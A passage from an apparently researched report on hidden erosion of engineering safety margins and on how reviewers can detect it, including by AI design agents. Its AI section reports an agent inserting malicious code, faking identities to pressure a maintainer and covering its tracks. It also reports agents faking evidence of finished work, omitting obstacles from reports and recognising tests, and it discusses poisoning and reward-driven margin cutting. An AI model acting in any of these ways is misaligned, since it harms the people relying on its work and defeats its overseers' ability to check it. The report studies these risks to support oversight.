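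Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel created to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, comes closer to deliberate erosion, although it attacked machines in use rather than a design. Zero Day describes it as intended to damage the centrifuges gradually, without the engineers being able to identify the cause. It fed the operators false data so that the machines seemed to be working normally. Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread beyond the plant and made other computers crash.

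### An experiment with altered parts

We can't tell from these cases how often people notice a weakened part, because we hear only about the weakened parts someone found. An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know which parts they altered.

Sturm, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Cyber-physical vulnerabilities in additive manufacturing systems*, ran an experiment with 21 engineering students on a 3D-printing course, who worked in five groups. Each group designed a standard plastic test piece, checked the file, printed the part, measured it and pulled it in a machine until it broke. The researchers had secretly set up a lab computer to add a hidden cavity to every design. In four groups the cavity was where it would make the part break early, and in the fifth it was harmless. The students learned about the deception afterwards.

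| Stage | Groups that noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| Checking the file | 0 of 5 |
| Watching the whole print | 1 of the 2 that stayed |
| Measuring the finished part | 0 of 5 |
| Breaking the part | 4 of the 4 with a weakened part |
| Suspecting tampering | 0 of 5 |

Only one group noticed anything during printing. It saw a small dip in the surface but assumed the printer had later filled it in. When the weakened parts broke early, two groups attributed this to the way printed plastic varies in strength with direction. The other two found the cavity on the broken surface and blamed the printer. The group with the harmless cavity never noticed anything.

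The physical test revealed the weakness in all four weakened parts, but none of the students identified the cause. The study was small, and the students had no reason to expect sabotage. Professional inspectors who knew about the risk might do better. But the exercise required the students to break their parts. A manufacturer can't break the part it is about to sell, and Volvo seldom broke even its prototypes.

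The students' original files were also sound, so anyone who compared them with the printed parts could in principle have found the difference. If the designer weakens a part, however, the file and the part will match, and the reviewer has no sound original to compare them with unless someone makes a second design.

### What exposed each case

| Case | What someone had altered | What first exposed a problem |
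|---|---|---|
| Aneha | Earthquake calculations | The certifier's internal audit |
| Foundation piles | Construction records | A building that appeared to be sinking |
| fast16 | Simulation results | A leak, followed by outside analysis |
| Stuxnet | Machines and their readings | Crashes outside the intended target |
| Student experiment | Design files | Breaking the parts |

Recalculation then showed the extent of Aneha's falsification, but the auditors had first examined his work for another reason. In the experiment, the researchers had to tell the students why their parts had failed.

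This list is biased because it can't include undetected cases. Aneha's calculations broke the code, the building moved, and Stuxnet made computers crash. If someone eroded a design's margins but kept it within the code, it would pass an audit and a recalculation, and it might stand for decades. If it failed, investigators could have as much trouble establishing intent as NIST had at Champlain Towers South. The known cases are therefore likely to be cruder than any unknown ones. The lack of reports doesn't show that subtle erosion is rare, or that it happens at all.

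Japan's survey of 492 buildings avoids some of this bias because the checkers did not choose buildings in response to complaints or collapses. But they mainly checked whether each building was strong enough to meet the standard. To find erosion in designs that still meet the code, a survey would also need to record each design's margin above the minimum and whether the designer's discretionary choices raised or lowered that margin.

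## Would AI design systems erode margins deliberately?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of an AI system deliberately eroding an engineering margin. But AI systems now do some of the same work as Aneha, and in July 2026 one of them tried to get a human reviewer to approve malicious software. How much this should worry a design reviewer depends on how much of the work AI does and what could lead it to favour weak designs.

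### What AI does in engineering design

Most of these systems are *agents*, meaning language models that run other software step by step to complete a task. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Structural Engineering Workflows with Large Language Model Agents*, describe a set of agents that interpret design codes, calculate loads and check whether structural members are strong enough. They report that the agents did about two hours of an expert's work in a few minutes.

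*DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on a realistic task at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. A neighbouring part of an engine had changed, so the structure behind the turbine needed a new strength analysis. The agent had to read the company's written procedure and prepare the new loads. The researchers included four changes that an ordinary script could not handle, two of which would have caused errors without warning. The loads were in imperial units, and the engine manufacturer had asked for an extra 4% on the forces in one direction. If the agent had missed the 4%, the analysis would have run normally and made the part look slightly stronger than it was.

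The agent handled all four changes correctly in ten runs out of ten, but this shows with 95% confidence only that it succeeds at least 74% of the time on this task. Pradas Gómez and colleagues compare an agent's reliability with a material allowable. An agent must pass 29 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 90% of the time, the level used for a B-basis strength. The A-basis level of 99% takes 299 passes. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and more capable models have appeared since, but Pradas Gómez and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

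Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, asked agents to turn written descriptions of ten irregular building frames into computer models, with ten attempts at each frame. The researchers counted an attempt as accurate if every result they monitored was within 1% of the result from a model they had built by hand. Accuracy averaged 90%. The agents ran on two fairly small language models, so larger ones might do better. In earlier work on flat frames, language models typically duplicated joints, left out members or connected members wrongly.

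These scores provide very little evidence about margins. Geng and colleagues specified the properties of every beam and column, so their agents could not reduce a frame's strength. Attempts were also counted as failures whether their results were too high or too low, so the 90% doesn't show whether the errors tended to make frames look stronger.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real design work. It gives language models practical design tasks in nine engineering fields and uses simulations to check whether the designs work. A test for erosion would also have to record how much safety margin each design had left.

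### How an AI could come to favour weak designs

There are at least four ways this could happen, and they differ in who, if anyone, wants the product to fail.

| Route | Who wants the failure |
|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | The AI system |
| Poisoned training data | Whoever altered the data |
| Hostile instructions | The user |
| Training that rewards passing checks | Nobody |

A *misaligned* model has goals its developers didn't intend, and a structural failure might serve one of them. *Poisoned* training data contains examples someone planted to change what the model learns, perhaps only for certain kinds of project. A hostile user could simply ask for a weaker design. The contractor in the Aneha case said he had only asked for less steel within the law. An AI system might well comply with such a request, because honest clients ask for the same thing to save money.

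In the last route, a model can erode margins without wanting anything to fail. Suppose a developer trains a model to design rods like the one that holds up the tank, and rewards it for passing the code check with as little steel as possible. The specification lets the designer assume either 30 or 36 kN for the tank's contents. The rod needs a diameter of 22.4 mm at the higher load but only 21.4 mm at the lower one, so assuming 30 kN saves 8% of the steel and earns a higher reward. After thousands of similar tasks, the model may take the lower figure whenever it has a choice. Training could also teach it to exploit simulator errors that make a design look better than it is, much as an optimiser does under the optimiser's curse.

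This route would erode margins, but not deliberately. It is probably the most likely of the four, since it needs no attacker and developers have commercial reasons to reward light, compliant designs. A reviewer could see the same one-sided choices as in sabotage.

Rewarding a model for passing checks may also encourage it to cheat. The evaluation organisation METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* in the newsletter Secure AI Now. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished the job. The engineering equivalent would be reporting a strength check that the agent never ran.

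### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what AI models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026, it asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious result. An agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

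AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its intended scope, but the agent sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. The incident therefore shows a model doing harm to finish a job, which is closer to cheating on a check than to trying to make something fail.

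The tendency varies widely between models. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). A firm that tests one model for this behaviour therefore learns little about the next one it buys.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran further experiments for AISI in simulated versions of the test and reported them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.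 A design agent that reasoned like this might treat a real bridge as a practice problem, and its written explanation would be poor evidence of why it had assumed a low load.

An agent sizing beams has less reason to deceive anyone than the agent in this incident did, because it can usually finish its task honestly. But the maintainer could recognise the code as malicious and reject it, whereas an eroded design may consist entirely of choices that the building code permits.

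### What developers and METR say about the risk

Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk that its models will act against their developers' intentions. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) called the risk of actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. One reason was that in controlled tests, Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its own work.

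Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that the company has missed. It also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and that category presumably covers much of the danger from poisoned data. But it lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Engineering design could be one such context.

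In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

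This verdict is only partly reassuring for engineering because it concerns catastrophic harm, and one undersized bracket wouldn't count. Choosing the lower of two permitted values also takes less skill than evading a company's security, so a model's limited capability is less likely to prevent it. A model would still have to make such choices consistently, and engineers could read the logs of those choices.

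OpenAI's findings bear more directly on whether a reviewer can rely on an agent's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, or published safety assessment, for two models that OpenAI released in November 2026. They performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In a structural report, the omission might be a load case that the agent couldn't run. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

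Anthropic has also searched about 481 million transcripts in its records for misconduct. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found four incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and no others as serious. However, the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so an agent that quietly undersized a beam on an isolated computer would not have stood out.

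Expert review may not make up for the gaps in automated searches. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors barely beat chance at telling sabotaged research from honest work. The auditors' AUROC (the probability of rating a random sabotaged example as more suspicious than a random honest one) was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

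### Prepare now, or deal with ordinary error first?

One argument for preparing now comes from AISI's experience. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Engineers could make the same mistake with more lasting results, because a bridge designed in 2026 may still be in use in 2076. One model may also design thousands of parts. If it tends to choose low loads, all those parts will share the weakness, whereas human engineers' habits would vary.

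The opposing argument is that ordinary error already does a lot of damage and should be addressed first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It points out that plain unreliability could also cause severe harm, and cites two accidents in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

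Current evidence supports this argument. Geng and colleagues' agents got about one in ten attempts wrong, and honest errors were also common in the Japanese designs that NILIM's checkers examined. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 AI-produced designs, of which 1,000 contain honest errors and one contains sabotage. A check that catches half the honest errors would prevent far more failures than a perfect test for sabotage, unless the sabotaged design is extraordinarily dangerous.

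Some precautions help with both problems. Pradas Gómez and colleagues noticed that they were more tempted to accept their agent's work once a second AI had approved it, and that they began reading the agent's conclusion before checking its reasoning. They suggest planting errors in agents' work to keep engineers alert, as airports insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans. Nobody has yet shown that this works for engineers, but a reviewer who is alert to mistakes should also be harder to deceive.

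The two positions differ over designs that contain no error. Repeating a calculation will reveal a missing column whether an agent left it out by accident or on purpose. But as the Aneha case suggested, it won't expose erosion that stays within the code. Someone has to measure the margins as well, which takes time that could go into looking for mistakes.

There is a good case for measuring safety margins now in designs for structures such as dams and hospitals, even if sabotage by AI seems very unlikely. These measurements would also catch erosion by a model that had simply learned to pass checks with as little material as possible. For a cheap bracket that is easy to replace, the time is probably better spent looking for mistakes.

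## What can a reviewer tell from a single design?

A single design is the hardest case for a reviewer, who has no other design to compare it with and no record of the designer's earlier work. The reviewer can still do more than confirm that each utilisation ratio is below 1.0. For nuclear plants, the NRC requires someone other than the original designers to verify a design, for instance through a design review, a different or simpler calculation, or testing. A reviewer looking for lost margin can adapt all of these methods.

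### Tracing each assumption to its source

*Assumption tracing* means finding the source of every value the designer chose. Argonne National Laboratory's *Design review checklist* (2024) includes a check that assumptions are "adequately described and reasonable". To find lost margin, the reviewer also has to ask which other permitted values the designer rejected, and why.

The 24 mm rod from the first section holds up the tank with a utilisation ratio of 0.80. The table shows what a reviewer might find.

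| Assumption | Source given | Cautious alternative | Ratio with that change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents weigh 30 kN | Data sheet | 36 kN, allowing for sludge | 0.87 |
| Diameter is exactly 24 mm | Drawing | 23.6 mm, the smallest permitted | 0.82 |
| No metal lost to rust | None | 0.5 mm lost all round | 0.87 |
| Pull is along the centre line | Standard formula | Pull is 1 mm off centre | 1.06 |

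The reviewer should ask the designer about the missing source for rust, but its absence is weak evidence of bad faith, since Volvo's engineers rarely recorded their reasons either. A genuine source can also be wrong, as J101 was for the wind farms. If an AI system produced the design, the reviewer should open the data sheet instead of relying on the system's explanation.

Tracing only works on assumptions that appear in the calculations. If the designer never considered wind on the tank, there is no number to trace. LeMessurier's original calculations for Citicorp Center similarly left out diagonal winds. To find an omitted load, the reviewer has to start from events instead of calculations, as in a scenario-based review.

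### Recalculating with every choice on the cautious side

In an *all-conservative recalculation*, the reviewer sets every discretionary choice to its cautious value at once. For the rod, this raises the ratio from 0.80 to 1.33. The reviewer should report this gap and its causes. Most of it comes from the off-centre pull. Without that change, the other three raise the ratio only to 0.98, which still passes.

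Even if the designer is right about everything else, a pull about 0.8 mm off centre brings the ratio to 1.0. The rod's safety therefore depends on how well its end connections keep the pull centred, which the reviewer can check next on the drawings.

A ratio of 1.33 doesn't mean that the rod will fail. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* warns that combining several conservative inputs can easily produce a "ridiculously unrealistic output value" without the analyst noticing. If the four cautious values each had an independent 5% chance of occurring, all four would occur together about once in 160,000 cases. Combining the four increases as independent errors gives a ratio of about 1.08 instead of 1.33.

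Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation limits conservative analysis to faults serious enough and likely enough to justify it, so that the resulting constraints aren't "unduly onerous". It also expects plant operators to use probabilistic methods. A reviewer could likewise use the figure calculated with all-conservative assumptions to find the choices that matter most, then estimate how likely the bad values are.

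Designs made in good faith also have a gap, and its size varies with ordinary design habits, as it did in the simulated office frames described earlier. Without a second design, the reviewer can't tell whether a competent engineer would have left a smaller gap for this rod.

### What did each reduction buy?

Suppose the designer of a steel frame made two changes, each of which reduced the frame's capacity by 5%. A lighter beam saved 40 kg, and a smaller end plate saved 1 kg. Saving weight is a good explanation for the lighter beam but a poor one for the smaller plate.

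However, a designer who cared only about weight would take any saving the code allowed, including the last kilogram. The plate would be harder to explain if the designer had also rejected a thinner stiffener (a plate that stops steel from buckling) that would have saved more weight, 10 kg, for the same 5% loss of capacity.

| Possible reduction | Capacity lost | Weight saved | Saving per 1% of capacity | Designer's choice |
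|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter beam | 5% | 40 kg | 8 kg | Accepted |
| Thinner stiffener | 5% | 10 kg | 2 kg | Rejected |
| Smaller end plate | 5% | 1 kg | 0.2 kg | Accepted |

We can assume the designer has a threshold, the smallest weight saving that would justify giving up 1% of capacity. Accepting the beam means the threshold was at most 8 kg, and rejecting the stiffener means it was at least 2 kg. But accepting the end plate means it was at most 0.2 kg. No single threshold fits all three choices, so something other than weight must have influenced at least one of them.

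There may be a good reason for the smaller plate. It might save a day of welding or fit a space that the larger one doesn't, so the reviewer should also ask about cost, time and performance. Even a pointless reduction may be careless rather than deliberate. Perhaps the designer copied the plate from an old drawing.

The test is also easy to defeat if the reviewer looks only at totals. Together, the beam and end plate reductions save 41 kg for about 10% of capacity, or roughly 4 kg for each 1%, which looks reasonable. A designer who wanted a weaker frame could present them as one change to hide the harmful reduction behind the useful one, though an honest designer might also combine them for convenience. The reviewer should therefore ask for the saving from each reduction separately.

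Brahma and colleagues describe a related tool, the margin value method, which scores each margin by its size, how much it harms performance and how much change it can absorb. A reviewer could use the same method to score margins that the designer has removed. If a margin reduced performance only slightly and could absorb a lot of change, an honest designer would normally have wanted to keep it.

### Inferring an objective from choices

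Working out the designer's price is a simple form of *inverse optimisation*. Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given objective. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the reverse process, which starts with decisions and looks for an objective or constraints that would make them the best available, or nearly so. The analyst first has to assume a model of how the decision-maker chooses.

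No published work seems to use the method to look for sabotage in an engineering design, so the frame example is an untested extension of it. *Generative Optimization* (2024) does suggest using it in engineering to infer a bicycle maker's unwritten requirements from its earlier designs.

A reviewer's main obstacle is that different objectives can lead to the same design. A designer who wanted the frame to fail would accept all three reductions, but so would one who wanted to save weight and saw no value in spare capacity. The pattern in the table, with the stiffener rejected, doesn't fit a simple wish for weakness. It might come from carelessness, an unstated goal or an attempt at concealment.

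In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove a general version of this for linear problems, in which the objective and the limits are all straight-line relationships. When one decision is uniquely the best, a range of objectives would have led to it, and seeing the same decision again doesn't narrow that range. For example, if the designer had accepted only the lighter beam, any trade-off value from 2 to 8 kg would explain the frame, and a hundred copies of the frame would leave the reviewer with the same range.

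Decisions made under different conditions give a much better chance of finding a model that predicts what the decision-maker will do next, according to *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (2020). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) comes closest to detecting hostile intent. In one of its examples, an observer repeatedly changes the penalty for moving away from a set of sensors and looks for agents whose responses suggest that they are cooperating to avoid detection. A reviewer with only one finished design can't run repeated tests like this.

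In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the method on real plans from a plant run by the chemical company Dow. They found that the planners cared most about avoiding shortages and keeping production cycles a consistent length. But they had past plans to learn from, and an expert planner who helped them list the possible objectives and later confirmed that the results made sense. A reviewer may have neither, and a dishonest designer's account of the objectives would be of little use.

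The nearest precedent for judging one lawful design comes from politics. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (Smith and Boutilier, 2024) examines the congressional map that Iowa adopted for 2022. An independent commission drew that map after the state legislature rejected the commission's first one. Compared with the rejected map, the adopted one had 16% less population imbalance, but its efficiency gap, a measure of how unevenly wasted votes are split between the two parties, was 372% larger. The largest departure from the ideal district population fell from 63 people to 53, in districts of almost 800,000. This trade looks a lot like giving up 5% of a frame's capacity to save 1 kg.

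Smith and Boutilier nevertheless concluded that the map might not be the result of favouring Republicans, because the objective that best explained it gave all the weight to equal population. They acknowledge that another group, whose simulations allowed districts to differ in population by up to 0.5%, found the efficiency gap unusual enough to suggest gerrymandering. The two groups disagree partly because they treat small differences in population differently. A reviewer's verdict on the end plate would similarly depend on whether they counted, say, welding time as a legitimate goal. The map's reviewers could also compare it with a rejected alternative, which is a good reason to ask a designer what alternatives they rejected.

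### Testing the finished part

A physical test doesn't depend on the designer's honesty or on the reviewer thinking of the right question. *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing* (de Vries, 2026), a thesis on concrete bridges, divides load tests into three rough groups. A diagnostic test uses a small or moderate load to measure how a structure responds, a *proof load test* uses a large load to show that the structure is strong enough, and a collapse test loads the structure until it fails.

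When a structure survives a proof load, we can rule out every strength below that load. Of the two beams from the section on code checks, the original has an average capacity of 200 and the weaker version 170, while the largest load in service averages 100. The table assumes that the test does not damage a beam that survives.

| Proof load | Chance that the original breaks | Chance that the weaker beam breaks | Probability that a surviving weaker beam fails in service |
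|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.0038 |
| 140 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.0017 |
| 160 | 2% | 28% | 0.0002 |

At a proof load of 140, both beams nearly always survive, so a pass barely helps the reviewer tell whether someone has weakened the design. A weaker beam that passes is less than half as likely to fail in service as an untested one, because the test rules out the weakest examples. To be about as reliable as the untested original, the weaker beam would have to pass a load of around 160, which would break more than a quarter of such beams.

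Bridge owners face the same trade-off. The usual American method of proof load testing multiplies a standard traffic load by 1.4. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2023) repeated the calculation behind that number in *Proof Load Testing Method by the American Association of State Highway* and got a reliability index of 2.52 over two years, or about a 0.6% chance of failure. A factor of 1.2 gave about 10%, and 1.6 gave about 0.008%. The original calculation assumes that a bridge is 12% stronger than the test has shown, which they criticise as speculative.

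Taking measurements during a load test can reduce the load required. In case studies, de Vries combined such measurements with laboratory data or a calculation model and cut the required load by up to 25%, compared with methods that rely only on the load the bridge survived. But it's hard to show that a structure with many parts is reliable by testing only a few of them. Nobody can apply hurricane loads to a finished tower either, and a short test can't verify an allowance for ageing.

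A manufacturer that makes a product in quantity can test a prototype to destruction. An industry team's report for the Aerospace Corporation (2015) examined 170 design defects in space systems that reviewers had missed and that came to light only in factory tests or in orbit. In 43% of cases, the lack of engineering model testing during development contributed to the problem. In 30%, reviewers had failed to spot deficiencies in a completed analysis, and in 60% the review team had lacked the right expertise. These were presumably ordinary mistakes, but a prototype test that applied the right load could also expose a deliberate weakness.

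### Why an odd choice seldom reveals a motive

Suppose the reviewer of the steel frame finds no good explanation for the smaller end plate. This is strong evidence of sabotage only if honest designs very rarely contain pointless reductions. As an illustration, assume that one design in 10,000 is sabotaged and that every sabotaged design contains a pointless reduction. If one honest design in six also contained one, roughly the rate of accidental calculation errors in the Japanese audits, the finding would raise the probability of sabotage to only about one in 1,700.

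The reviewer can be much more confident about the design itself. They can calculate that the rod reaches its limit when the pull is 0.8 mm off centre, and that the chosen end plate saves 1 kg but reduces the frame's capacity by 5%. Those findings can justify asking for a better connection or a larger plate, even though they show only that the designs are fragile or unexplained. Evidence of why the designer made these choices usually has to come from outside the design, such as from messages, earlier versions or a consistent bias across many other choices.

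## Which patterns across many choices would point to deliberate bias?

One odd choice is weak evidence of a designer's motive, but a long run of choices that all reduce the margin is harder to explain by chance. Financial auditors face the same problem. A company's accounts contain many estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid, and the rules usually allow a range of figures for each. A manager can pick a flattering figure every time without breaking a rule. Auditors have a written procedure for detecting this, and researchers have tested statistical methods on known cases.

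### How auditors look for bias

Paragraph 32 of IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 540* (2023) requires auditors to consider whether management's judgements may indicate bias, "even if they are individually reasonable".

Auditors start by comparing earlier estimates with what happened. They then examine the current estimates, for instance by checking that the assumptions agree with those elsewhere in the accounts and that any change since last year had a good reason. They may also work out their own range of reasonable figures. Finally, they consider the estimates as a group. Suppose a company sets money aside for ten different losses, and the auditors think anything from £0.9 million to £1.1 million is reasonable for each. If management chooses £0.92 million all ten times, every figure is acceptable, but profit is £0.8 million higher than if it had chosen £1 million each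 time.

IAASA states that indicators of bias, such as a pattern like this, are not themselves misstatements, but auditors have to record them and reconsider how much they trust the rest of the accounts. The bias is fraudulent only if management intends to mislead. IAASA's standard leaves auditors to decide how consistent a pattern must be before it counts as an indicator.

In its response to the *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey*, the professional body CPA Australia called spotting and responding to signs of bias a minor difficulty. It called challenging management's judgements and reviewing the outcomes of past estimates moderate difficulties. Reviewing outcomes would be much harder for an engineer. A company usually learns within a year or two whether its customers have paid, but an engineer would have to wait decades to compare a 50-year rust allowance with the actual rust.

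### How well statistical tests detect known manipulation

Researchers have looked for the same bias in companies' published accounts. Most of their methods use *accruals*, the difference between a firm's profit and its cash flow in a given year, which includes sales that customers haven't paid for yet. A model predicts the firm's normal accruals, usually from its earlier years, and researchers treat any difference between the actual and predicted figures as possible manipulation. The widely used Jones model bases its prediction on the firm's size, the change in its revenue, and its property and equipment.

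Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested five such models in 1995. A textbook chapter, *Earnings management*, repeats several of their tests on one randomly chosen year from each of 1,000 firms. The tests should have wrongly flagged inflated profits in 5% of those years. The three simplest models came close to that rate, while two versions of the Jones model flagged about 8%. The chapter then adds a known amount of false profit to each chosen year. The models generally caught well under half of the manipulations smaller than 10% of a firm's assets.

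A manipulation of that size could double a typical firm's reported profit, and these models would probably miss it. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* (Feng, Shan and Taylor, 2017) puts the average firm's annual profit at about 4% of its assets.

Other researchers have used real cases. In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) studied firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had acted against for allegedly misstating their accounts. They combined seven measures from the accounts into an *F-score*, which is 1 for a firm of average risk and higher for a riskier one. Feng and colleagues tested accrual models on similar cases, choosing the cut-off that minimised the total cost of false alarms and missed cases. An article from the Kelley School of Business gives an example with typical error rates for newer models.

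| Test | Known manipulators flagged | Other firms flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score above 1.00 | 69% | 36% | 1.9 |
| F-score above 1.85 | 33% | 10% | 3.3 |
| F-score above 2.45 | 19% | 5% | 3.8 |
| Accrual models (Feng and colleagues) | 16% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Newer models (Kelley example) | 70% | 40% | 1.8 |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is the first percentage divided by the second. It is how many times more likely a test is to flag a manipulator than another firm, and it is below 4 for all of these tests.

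Manipulation is also rare, so most flags are false alarms. An F-score above 1.00 picked out 339 of the 494 known cases, but also 48,282 other sets of annual accounts, or 142 false alarms for each case it caught. Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models on their own data and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud. They concluded that all seven were too expensive for auditors to use. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, reported better accuracy from combining the F-score with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of numbers.

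These error rates apply only to manipulators who were caught. Dechow and colleagues point out that nobody can test how well a model finds manipulators the SEC missed, and some of the "other firms" in the table may be among them.

Their study also found that the average F-score of misstating firms rose for up to three years before the misstatement. Managers may expand too fast and then hide the disappointing results, or they may use up their lawful freedom before they break the rules. If designers do the latter, a run of lawful reductions could be an early warning of falsified calculations like Aneha's. But a designer that can do enough damage within the code has no need to falsify calculations.

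AI reviewers have had mixed results in detecting known cases of misleading company reporting. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 294 misleading passages from the reports of companies that the SEC had acted against. Given only the passages, GPT-5.5 flagged about 4% of them, and the best model flagged about 25%. In a separate task that also provided the original and corrected figures, GPT-5.5 recognised all 34 misleading explanations. The comparison may make deception much easier to detect, but neither task included honest examples, so GPT-5.5 may flag any explanation that is shown with a correction.

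### Counting which way the choices lean

The simplest test to carry over to engineering is a *sign test*. The reviewer lists the designer's discretionary choices, marks whether each one leans towards more or less margin, and counts each kind. Suppose 16 out of 20 lean towards less margin. If the designer were equally likely to go either way and made each choice independently, the probability that 16 or more would lean towards less margin is about 1 in 170.

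For a fair count, the reviewer should list the choices and set a neutral value for each before seeing what the designer chose. Otherwise, the reviewer is most likely to list the choices that look suspicious. The neutral value might be the middle of the permitted range or the value most engineers use.

The sign test can show bias, but not intent, because an honest optimiser also leans towards less margin. If it does so in 80% of its choices on average, it will do so in at least 16 out of 20 about 63% of the time. A reviewer should therefore compare an optimiser's design with others that similar software has produced for the same kind of product with the same goal, rather than with what an even-handed designer would produce. If those designs usually have 15 to 17 choices that lean towards less margin, a design with 16 is not unusual.

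Accounting researchers have had the same difficulty. A growing firm naturally has larger accruals, and Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found in *The effects of firm growth* that models which ignore growth produce too many false alarms. *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* recommends comparing each firm with another that is performing similarly. This reduces false alarms but also makes manipulation harder to detect. In simulations quoted by Feng and colleagues, matching lowered the detection rate for manipulation worth 2% of assets from 38% to 27%.

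A count also doesn't measure how much each choice changes capacity. Sixteen choices that each remove 1% of a part's capacity and four that each add 10% would together leave the part about 25% stronger. The reviewer should therefore calculate the combined effect on capacity as well as the count.

### More specific signs

An AI designer that reduces safety margins only to save weight can be expected to consider how much material each reduction saves, while one trying to make the product fail would also consider where the reduction is and whether anyone will notice. This difference suggests some narrower tests.

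| Sign | Data needed | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions concentrated where failure would be worst | The consequence of each part's failure, rated by someone who hasn't seen the margins | Less critical parts of the same design |
| Reductions concentrated where inspection is weakest | The inspection plan and the margin on each part | Parts that are equally critical but easier to inspect |
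| Values bunched just above the code minimum | Earlier versions of the calculations | Parts that passed narrowly at the first attempt |
| Choices that change with the stated use or scrutiny | Repeated designs from almost identical briefs | The same brief with a different stated use or level of review |

#### Where the reductions are

Suppose ten of the 20 choices concern parts whose failure could kill someone, and all ten reduce the margin, compared with six of the other ten. If the 16 reductions were distributed at random among the 20 choices, all ten critical choices would be reductions only about 4% of the time. A general preference for lightness can't explain the difference, because both groups come from the same design.

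A pattern of cutting margins most in critical parts could still have an innocent cause. Those parts may also be the heaviest, so an optimiser would save the most material there. The reviewer can allow for this by comparing choices that save similar amounts of material. The pattern would still be surprising, because standards often require more caution where failure would be worse, as with A-basis strengths.

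The reviewer can use the same method to check whether margins are thinner on parts that are hard to inspect, by comparing them with equally critical parts that are easier to reach. A part sealed inside a wall may need a smaller rust allowance because it stays dry, so the reviewer should also check the conditions the designer assumed.

#### Bunching at the code minimum

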